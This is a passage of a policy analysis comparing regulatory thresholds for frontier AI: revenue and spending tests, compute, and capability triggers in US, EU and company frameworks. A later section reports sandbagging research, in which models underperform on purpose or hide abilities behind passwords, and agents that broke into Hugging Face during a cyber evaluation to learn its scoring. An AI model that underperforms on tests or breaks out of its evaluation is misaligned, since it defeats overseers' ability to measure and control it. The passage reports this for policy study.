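Affiliates are companies under common control. Counting their revenue stops a large company from avoiding the threshold by placing its AI work in a small subsidiary, but it also means that an acquisition can immediately change a developer's status. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*, xAI was earning less than $1 billion a year in late 2025, before the rocket company SpaceX bought it. SpaceX's revenue now counts toward xAI's total, so xAI would be a large developer even with no revenue of its own.

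An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at $100 million. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025) lists the $500 million figure among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opposition.

Revenue also lags behind capability. If a start-up with no sales releases a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations in February 2028 and earns $2 billion from it that year, the company becomes a large developer only in January 2029, and the Illinois audit requirement applies 90 days later. For about eleven months, while the model is new and outsiders understand it least, the company has only the lighter duties.

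Accounting choices can also determine whether a company near the revenue threshold counts as a large developer. When customers buy access to a model through a cloud platform, OpenAI books only the share it receives from the cloud company, while Anthropic books the full price, according to Epoch AI. Suppose customers pay $700 million for a developer's models through cloud platforms and the developer keeps 60%. Its revenue is $700 million by Anthropic's method and $420 million by OpenAI's, so it counts as a large developer only by Anthropic's method. The word "gross" in the statutes suggests the higher figure but does not settle whether the developer or the cloud company made the sale.

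### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The first version of the federal proposal, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act that House members released in June 2026, relied on revenue even more heavily. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a company needed more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year to count as a frontier developer, and more than $500 million to count as a large one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws have no revenue minimum for the lower tier. Under the draft, a laboratory funded by investors could have trained any model without reporting to the government, as long as its revenue was $50 million or less.

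*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, calls this the "Ilya loophole" after Ilya Sutskever, whose start-up, Safe Superintelligence, was worth $32 billion when the post's author last heard. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan changed the test in the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July 2026. The bill turns one part of the earlier draft into legislation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

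All three tiers require a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the duties, which accumulate from one tier to the next.

| Tier | Size test over the previous 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Transparency reports; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Published safety framework; annual independent audit; federal registration |
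| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in gross revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

The Canary Institute estimates in a post that about five companies would be in the top tier. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these figures but not lower them.

The bill's thresholds are three-year totals. The revenue threshold for large developers averages less than $17 million a year, compared with $500 million in the state laws, and the spending threshold averages about $333 million a year. For most companies near the large tier, spending will therefore determine whether they fall into it. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue that spends $250 million a year on AI is a large developer under the state laws but would be in the lowest federal tier, because it spends only $750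 million in three years. A developer with $30 million in annual revenue that spends $400 million a year would be a large developer under the bill but not under the state laws.

This difference matters because the federal bill would displace the state rules. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing or incident reporting. The sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws they mean. The first company in the example would then no longer have to publish a framework or, in Illinois, pay for an audit, and no state could restore those duties by setting a lower threshold.

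### What counts as development spending

The bill counts amounts a company pays or incurs for "artificial intelligence development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". This is far broader than the rental cost of a final training run, which SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act used. It includes salaries, data, experiments and failed runs. It also covers every kind of AI the company works on, so a carmaker's self-driving research counts alongside its language model.

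The U.S. House of Representatives bill also counts these amounts regardless of how the company treats them in its accounts or on its tax return. Suppose a developer buys 10,000 chips for training at $40,000 each. Spreading the $400 million cost evenly over six years would put $200 million in the first three. Under the bill, the whole $400 million seems to count at once and then drop out of the total after 36 months. A company cannot stay below a threshold by choosing a slower depreciation schedule, but a single large purchase could move it into a higher tier and back out three years later.

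The list of development costs does not include running a finished model for customers. A company that uses the same chips for training and for serving customers therefore has to divide their cost between the two. If it spent $1.6 billion on chips in three years and attributes 60% of their use to development, its total is $960 million and it is not a large developer. At 65%, the total is $1.04 billion and it qualifies as one. Detailed usage records would let an auditor check the split, but audits are required only once the company is a large developer.

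Spending on security and evaluation counts toward the threshold, whereas Casper and colleagues propose exempting work done only to reduce risks to society. A company just below $1 billion could therefore cross the threshold by spending more on testing its models. The effect is probably small, since most companies that spend nearly that much would soon cross it anyway.

The definition of an affiliate has a more serious gap. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a parent that owns a laboratory directly. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion and earned $20 million would then remain in the lowest tier even if its direct parent earned $30 billion, because the parent's revenue would not count. This looks like a drafting mistake, and adding "directly or" before "through" would fix it.

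### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic (2026) proposed a different combination in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. The rules would cover a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations and also passes one of two size tests, annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The company expects that dangerous models may eventually need less compute, and suggests adding a capability threshold when that happens.

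The biggest difference from the FRONTIER Act is that either revenue or spending can satisfy Anthropic's size test, so a laboratory with no sales that spends $2 billion a year meets that test but not the bill's. Counting only revenue from AI also prevents a supermarket chain from qualifying as a large AI company because of its grocery sales. But it is unclear how much revenue to attribute to AI when a software company adds an AI assistant to a product that customers were already buying.

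Anthropic's framework has a lower compute threshold (10^25 operations) than the state laws and the House bill, but no lower tier of duties for smaller developers. A developer that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, has $300 million in annual revenue and spends $600 million on AI would have no duties under the framework, but would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents under the state laws and the House bill. The lower compute threshold therefore covers additional models only from large companies.

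In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft classifies models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, the same threshold as in the framework. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that this threshold no longer marked the frontier. He accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

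Whether Sacks is right depends on whether the draft keeps the framework's size test. At the October 2026 transaction price for an H100, 10^25 operations cost about $19 million. Many start-ups can raise that much, so a law with only that threshold would reach them. With the size test, a start-up would also need $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in annual spending, and only a few have either. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That suggests the draft keeps the test, but Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) attributes the size thresholds only to the framework. Even with the test, Sacks's word "eventually" is partly justified, because more companies will pass a fixed $1 billion as the industry grows.

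Anthropic's public reply did not address him. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, responded to four other criticisms, about the override of state laws, the government's power to block a model, the amount of harm that would justify blocking one, and the lessons of the summer's security incidents (thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Most of the published criticism came from people who thought the draft was too weak. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected that evaluators would need no government license and would compete to offer the least demanding checks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic agreed to rewrite the wording on state laws.

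The Senate may choose yet another test. In September 2026, Semafor reported that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were preparing an unreleased bipartisan bill. Cruz said it concerned catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. The three had drafted the bill by mid-October, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, but Congress was out of session until after the November elections and had not passed any federal AI law.

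### Regulating the company instead of the model

All of these proposals still require a large model before the company's size matters. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, go further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). They would make the business itself the trigger, using a measure such as its total annual spending on AI research and development.

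One argument for basing thresholds on the developer is that training compute is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do as developers find other ways to improve it. Another is that danger can come from how a company operates, not only from the models it releases. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. Thieves may steal its training methods, which are not specific to one model. The same security team and managers are responsible for every model it builds. Rules about security, internal use and whistleblowers therefore apply most naturally to the company, just as the Federal Reserve supervises a large bank rather than each of its loans.

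A threshold based on company size also gives a company few reasons to design its models around the law. The company cannot avoid regulation by keeping a training run at 9 × 10^25 operations or by splitting one model into three. To get below a spending threshold, it would have to do less AI research, sell part of the business or hide the spending.

Bommasani and colleagues are more skeptical in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which cautions against customary measures of company size, such as revenue and head count, because they ignore what is specific to AI. A company with few employees can build a very influential model, while one with many employees may do little with AI. California's legislature nevertheless used revenue in SB 53 a few months later, but only to distinguish among developers that had already crossed the compute threshold.

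The two positions are closer than they seem because the California report's objection applies most strongly to revenue, which can include sales of cars or groceries that have nothing to do with AI. Spending on AI research excludes those sales, and it rises when a company hires researchers or buys chips, before it has a product. But neither measure would identify a small company with a strong model.

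### Four developers

The developers below are illustrations. The last column applies a trigger like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, here set at $1 billion in annual AI spending.

| Developer | Largest model, revenue and AI spending per year | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | Spending alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich laboratory without revenue | 2 × 10^26 operations; $0; $2 billion | Lighter duties | Lowest tier | Covered | Covered |
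| Conglomerate with a modest model | 1.2 × 10^26; $80 billion, of which $50 million from AI; $300 million | Full duties | Lowest tier | Not covered | Not covered |
| Foreign developer | 6 × 10^25; $700 million, all from AI; $1.5 billion | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Lean developer with a strong model | 4 × 10^25; $80 million, all from AI; $150 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

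Some companies can fund large development budgets without revenue. Jeff Bezos's start-up Prometheus, which plans to build an "artificial general engineer", raised $12 billion, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). That would fund $2 billion of research a year for six years without any sales. The Canary Institute's post credits the FRONTIER Act with closing the loophole for companies like this, but the Act closes it only partly. Such a company would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, and the Secretary of Commerce could order it to stop using a dangerous model. But it would not need a published framework, an audit or a verification organization, and only a verification organization has a duty to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary.

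It is hard to see whom the $50 million revenue condition protects. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an audit even without customers. Deleting the condition would add only laboratories with almost no sales to the large tier, and these are the laboratories the revision was meant to reach.

The state laws give their heaviest duties to the conglomerate, whose model is probably well behind the frontier. The California report predicts this error, although the cost is modest for a company with $80 billion in revenue. Spending tests avoid the error here only because the company spends little on AI. If it also spent $4 billion a year on self-driving cars, it would fall in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, and a licensed organization would assess its mediocre language model.

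The revenue and spending tests both count money earned or spent outside the United States, so a foreign company can cross either threshold. DeepSeek, for example, raised $7.4 billion in 2026, enough to spend more than $1 billion a year. But costs differ between countries, so a developer that pays its engineers half as much as an American rival can do the same research for less money and stay below the spending threshold. American regulators would also struggle to inspect the accounts of a private foreign company. They have some leverage if it sells in the United States, but very little if it publishes its models for anyone to download.

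None of the tests in the table covers the lean developer, which could have trained its model partly on the outputs of a stronger one. At October 2026 prices, 4 × 10^25 operations cost about $76 million, which is within the company's annual budget. Legislators know about this gap, and a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, SB 3261, repeats SB 53's warning about models from smaller companies.

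Closing the gap with a size test would mean lowering the threshold to about $100 million, which would cover many companies with harmless models and no longer spare start-ups. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is easier to defend if the largest spenders reach each dangerous capability first, as Pilz and colleagues argue the largest users of compute do, and if governments use the time before others catch up to prepare. The second half of Anthropic's framework asks governments to invest in making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from. Disease surveillance and stockpiles work regardless of whose model an attacker used, but Anthropic says they take years to build.

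## What the model can do: capability triggers

The lean developer in the last comparison has a strong model, a modest budget and few sales, so no test of compute, cost or company size covers it. A law could still cover this developer with a capability trigger, which applies the law's duties to any model that can do a specified thing, whatever its developer spent on it.

An absolute trigger covers any model with a specified ability, such as giving a beginner enough help to make a known toxin. A relative trigger covers any model that performs about as well as the best current models. Suppose a test of dangerous biological skill runs from 0 to 100, and a model that scores 60 or more gives real help to an attacker. The best model scores 70 in 2026 and 90 in 2028, while an older model stays at 68. An absolute trigger at 60 covers the older model in both years. A relative trigger set five points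 below the best score covers it in 2026 but not in 2028, although it can still help someone make a toxin.

Executive Order 14110 defined dual-use models by absolute abilities, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. New York's original RAISE Act used a relative test for distilled models, which counted if their capabilities were similar to the teacher model's. The EU's test is also relative.

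### The AI Act's test

Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", as quoted by the law firm Paul Weiss. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to these capabilities. Under a literal reading, a model that falls well behind the leaders stops posing systemic risk, even if it could help a poisoner as much as before.

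The definition also leaves open how close a model must come to the leaders to match them. In their work on auditing, Brundage and colleagues use a looser definition, under which a frontier model is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Epoch AI found the best open-weight models six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities, which makes them frontier models by the one-year rule but not on a strict reading of "match or exceed".

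The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two ways a model can enter the systemic-risk class. Under point (a), a model qualifies if suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them. Under point (b), the Commission can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

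As of 27 July 2026, Article 51 named no benchmark or score, though the Commission has the power to add them. A developer that trained a model with fewer than 10^25 operations and wanted to check it against point (a) would have to choose its own tests and compare the results with those of rivals, who may not have published theirs. The Commission's guidelines tie the notification duty to compute, so few developers will classify their models on capability alone.

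For its own decisions under point (b), the Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024) reproduces. The first three are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and training compute, which the Commission may infer from estimated cost, training time or energy use. The fourth is the type of input and output, including unusual types such as biological sequences. The fifth covers benchmark results, the ability to learn new tasks, autonomy and access to tools. The last two concern reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and the Commission also considers the number of registered end users.

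Only the fifth criterion is directly about what a model can do. The others describe what went into it, what kind of data it handles or how many people use it, so the European Commission could designate a model on a mix of every type of metric in this field. In its answers to common questions, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". These broad criteria let the Commission designate a model that the compute count misses, but they also make the outcome hard for a developer to predict, because the Act does not set a weight for each criterion.

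According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer whose model meets point (a) can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but must prove it. A developer can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after a designation, and only with new, objective and detailed reasons. A designation does not lapse automatically as frontier models improve, which is odd for a relative test. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk.

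The European Commission had announced no designation on capability grounds by early December 2026. It mentioned none in its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which marked the start of its enforcement powers on 2 August, or in its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* on 25 November. The panel's 60 members took up their posts only in June. So far they have helped to draft questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that broke out of their test environments, and have begun planning work on evaluations and specific risks. The leading models are probably all above 10^25 operations, so the Commission needs the power to designate models on capability grounds mainly for strong models below that threshold. One example is OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored close to GPT-5 and was probably trained with fewer than 10^25 operations.

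### Company thresholds

AI companies have more experience with absolute triggers than governments do. The largest developers publish frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the safeguards they will adopt when a model reaches each one. SB 53 gives these frameworks some legal weight in California. Large developers still set their own thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but they must explain those thresholds in their frameworks and may not make materially false statements about whether they comply with them.

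The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels for cybersecurity. A model at the High level removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model at the Critical level can, with suitable tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

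On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at that level, and it began a limited release two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI wrote the threshold, assessed the model against it and decided how to respond.

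Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones that could do much more damage. Anthropic itself assessed Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, and found that it had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Such assessments involve considerable judgment. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that it had not reached CB-2. Another assessor could have reached a different conclusion from the same test results.

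A company that sets its own thresholds can also change what it commits to do when a model crosses them. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and, Semafor reported, dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. But companies do not always decide in their own favor. OpenAI's finding on Astra led it to restrict a product it could otherwise have sold more widely.

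### The June 2026 directive

The US government has once restricted specific models without any published threshold. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had received an export control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the directive, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which describes it as the first known use of export control powers on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to ensure compliance.

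By Anthropic's account, the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cyber tasks, such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Export control law let the government act quickly against a specific model without first proving that it had crossed a capability threshold, but other developers could not learn from the case which abilities would prompt the same action.

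Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are also the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. Measures of compute or spending are the same for both, although users can do more with Mythos 5. A capability trigger therefore has to specify which product it applies to. Testing the model without its safeguards is more cautious, because users may find ways around them, as the government feared in this case, and a thief who stole the parameters could remove them.

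| Trigger | Kind | Who measures | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51(1)(a) | Relative | Mainly the developer | The developer, subject to the Commission's review |
| AI Act, Article 51(1)(b) | Equivalent to (a) in capability or impact | The Commission, with its scientific panel | The Commission |
| OpenAI's Critical level | Absolute | OpenAI | OpenAI's leadership |
| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | Absolute | Anthropic | Anthropic |
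| June 2026 directive | No published threshold | Not disclosed | US Commerce Department |

### Why capability is closest to the risk

A capability trigger relies only on the last of the three links between compute and risk, so errors in the first two don't affect it. It would exclude the film studio's harmless video model and cover the small company's model that can guide a beginner through making a toxin.

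A capability trigger also applies regardless of how a model gained its abilities. Better algorithms, distillation, reinforcement learning and cheaper chips all weaken the link between inputs and abilities, but they don't change what a test of the finished model measures. Lawyers also don't need to argue over whether synthetic data belongs to the "original training run".

Some dangerous abilities appear unintentionally, which is another reason to test for them directly. Anthropic limited access to an earlier Claude Mythos model to vetted partners because of its cyber skills. According to a commentary on Mondaq (2026), those skills seem to come from the model's general ability to understand and change complex software. A developer that trains a model to program well may also make it good at hacking, and this would not be apparent from the developer's budget or stated purpose.

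Even a perfect capability test would leave out part of the risk, because the same capability can be far more dangerous in an open-weight model than in one that a company monitors.

### Results come late

*Recital 112* of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, notes that developers allocate compute before training begins. The two-week notification period therefore starts as soon as a developer learns that its model will cross the compute threshold. Developers cannot know in the same way, before training, what a model will be able to do.

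The delay weakens duties such as protecting the model against theft. Suppose a developer trains a model for four months, then spends two months on reinforcement learning and six weeks on evaluations. If the duty to secure the parameters begins only when the model fails a safety test, a thief has had more than seven months to copy unprotected files. Employees may also have used the model internally for part of that time.

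Developers can test earlier by evaluating checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. OpenAI made its August statement on Astra more than three weeks before the formal designation, so a developer can give useful warning before the final result. Checkpoint tests underestimate a model's abilities if the developer has not yet done the later training that brings them out, or has not given the checkpoint the tools that the final product will have. They also come too late for duties that must apply from the first day of training, so a law needs another trigger for those.

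### A score depends on how the tester measures it

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work.

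A law covering any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, one working week, would exempt Sol under the strictest treatment of cheating and cover it under the other two. The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every four months. At that pace, a 24-fold difference equals about a year and a half of progress. By comparison, the two ways of counting Llama 3.1's training compute differed by at most 25%.

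None of METR's readings is simply the correct one. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, so a score that accepts cheating overstates its ability. But a model that finds a flaw in a scoring program has shown some skill with software, and legislators might want to count that in a law about cyberattacks. A legislature could settle the question by setting the rule in advance, as the European Commission did for training compute, though testers would have to update the rule whenever models found new ways to cheat.

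Effort and tools matter too. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.95^n

If a model succeeds on 5% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 64% over 20 attempts and 92% over 50. A tester who reports only the success rate per attempt would therefore underrate the model's usefulness to an attacker who can try 50 times. Repetition helps less in biology, where an attacker may have no easy way to tell a correct recipe from a wrong one. The right number of test attempts therefore depends on the harm, and a law with one rule for all tests would misjudge some harms.

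Small tests also give imprecise results. If a model passes 9 of 20 tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 66%, a range too wide to tell whether it exceeds a 50% threshold. A test with 400 tasks narrows the range to about five points either way. Running that many is affordable for automatically scored coding tasks but very expensive for trials in which volunteers attempt laboratory work with and without a model's help.

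### Saturation

A test saturates when the best models pass nearly all of it. METR wrote in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Two of the three readings for Sol are above that limit, so they would be unreliable even without any problem with cheating.

Saturation is a bigger problem for relative triggers, which have to separate the leaders from the models behind them. If the most capable model and five others all score 98%, a regulator cannot tell which of the five are as capable as the leader. An absolute trigger still works if its threshold is well below the top of the test, because a model that passes every task has certainly crossed a 50% threshold.

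But absolute triggers have a different problem at this stage. Developers often use an easy test to rule out danger, on the reasoning that a model can't help build a weapon if it fails basic laboratory questions. Once every new model passes, the test can no longer rule out danger, and developers must turn to harder tests or expert judgment. Anthropic's decisions on CB-2 are made this way, because a test of whether a model can help create a novel weapon is hard to build and would be dangerous to run in full.

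### Models that behave differently under test

A test measures a model's ability only if the model performs as well as it can. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while maintaining their performance on general tests. They also trained models to hide particular abilities unless a user entered a password. The experiments show that a developer could produce a falsely reassuring score, but they don't show that models underperform on their own, because the researchers caused the behavior in both cases.

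Fine-tuning is a partial remedy. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover an ability they had hidden. To check for hidden abilities this way, an evaluator needs permission to train the model as well as question it.

A model may also try to get around the test itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (August 2026) investigated and concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation was scored. The break-in revealed an alarming ability in a way the scoring rules did not cover, so a legal test that recorded only the intended score would have missed the most important result.

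### Who holds the evidence

Before release, a regulator depends on the company developing a model to learn whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, and that company will face the added regulation if it has.

The EU gives the Commission some means of checking. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, some about safety, security and independent external evaluations. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself. But its evaluation unit has only 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That is about one person for each model Epoch AI had found above 10^25 operations by mid-2025. If the forecast of 165 such models by the end of 2028 is right, each person would have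 to handle between four and five.

Outside evaluators could do much of this work. At a workshop in July 2026, the AI Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence from the developer, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It now wants advice on embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The Commission's *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop lists open questions, including whether evaluators should see models that the company uses only internally, how long they should stay, and on what grounds a company may redact or delay their findings.

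Brundage and colleagues rank audits in four levels by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Auditors can rule out material deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. Regulators therefore cannot yet enforce a capability trigger with confidence against a dishonest developer, though an honest developer's results may still be good evidence.

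Test results also go out of date. Developers constantly change their models, tools and safeguards, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding include its assumptions and lapse when those no longer hold, with new reviews after a major release or serious incident and automated monitoring in between. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a simpler rule that called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. Neither approach works well once a developer has published a model's parameters. Other people can then add tools and training that the developer never tested, and it cannot recall the copies if a later test shows that the model has crossed a threshold.

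### Margins and duties

A developer or regulator can allow for these errors by acting before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it passes 50% of a set of tasks, and better tools and prompts might raise its score by 15 points over the next six months. A trigger at 35% would leave room for that improvement. OpenAI took a similar approach in February 2026, when it applied its High cyber safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution.

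A margin increases over-inclusion, because some models between 35% and 50% will never become dangerous. It also works badly when tests are saturated. If developers must take precautions whenever they cannot rule out an ability, and no available test can rule it out for any strong model, the trigger will cover every leading model regardless of its abilities. That may be acceptable for a few years, but the law would then be using an absolute trigger as an expensive way to identify the leading models.

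Heim and Koessler propose that a metric that is easier to measure should decide who has to run the tests, and that the results should decide only whether the developer must adopt costly safeguards. Errors in testing then do less damage, because the developer of a model that wrongly passes still has to meet its reporting duties. But a small company with a strong model would still escape these rules unless the metric's threshold is low enough to include it or the regulator has some other way to find it.

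## Reinforcement learning and inference compute

A training compute threshold for mandatory capability tests makes sense only if the models that most need testing are among those trained with the most compute. Since late 2024, developers have made models much more capable with little or no additional training compute, by using reinforcement learning to teach them to reason their way to correct answers and by letting the finished models use far more compute on each question.

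### Reinforcement learning from a small base

When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to a 2025 essay by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which develops models that these thresholds cover. The essay argues that reasoning training improves a model more per operation than further pretraining does. Its main example is o1-high, which OpenAI probably built by giving GPT-4o reasoning training and letting it reason for longer before answering. o1-high scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on hard competition mathematics, compared with 50%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and the essay estimates that the same amount of further pretraining would have barely changed the scores.

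Some of the gains in this comparison came from the longer thinking time rather than from training. Reinforcement learning raised the score of a single model, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model.

Total training compute is least informative about a model's capability while reinforcement learning is a small part of the total. In 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and uses another 10^24 for reinforcement learning. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would raise the total from 5.1 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25, or by 18%, even if the extra training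 transformed the model. Another tenfold increase would bring the total to 1.5 × 10^26, above the American threshold. At a tenfold increase every four months, the two increases would take eight months.

Pretraining may no longer account for most training compute. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), from the AI coding company Cursor, reports that Cursor increased reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model and used more compute after pretraining than during it. Cursor later said that 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 went into additional training and reinforcement learning on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. If the base model accounts for the other 15%, Cursor added nearly six times the original compute. In the EU, a company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider once it adds a third of the original compute.

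Reinforcement learning may also become less efficient as developers do more of it. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates from OpenAI's published results that a developer needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. His earlier essay for Forethought, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites work that equates a tenfold increase in inference with roughly a three- to tenfold increase in pretraining. Together, the estimates imply that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves a model only about as much as two to three times as much pretraining. That is an efficient use of compute when reinforcement learning is 1% of pretraining compute, because the total rises by only 9%. Once the two are equal, the increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and more pretraining would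 be a better use of the compute.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns against relying on the 10,000-fold figure. Ord took it from a few points on a chart whose horizontal axis had no numbers, and a better algorithm can change the figure. In one experiment at a much smaller scale, performance rose more than twice as steeply with compute under one reinforcement learning method as under another.

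Pretraining still matters too. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studied models that play chess, where a computer can check every move exactly. Longer pretraining consistently helped when a model had many attempts and needed only one success. If developers divide their compute sensibly between pretraining and reinforcement learning, a total that includes both should become a better guide to ability than it was in 2025.

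Outsiders will find that total harder to check. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their rated speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, where much of the work is generating answers to learn from. At those rates, ten million H100-hours would yield between 5 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 operations in pretraining, or between 2 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^24 in reinforcement learning. If a cloud company knew the hours but not the stage of training, its estimate could be off by a factor of seven.

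### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

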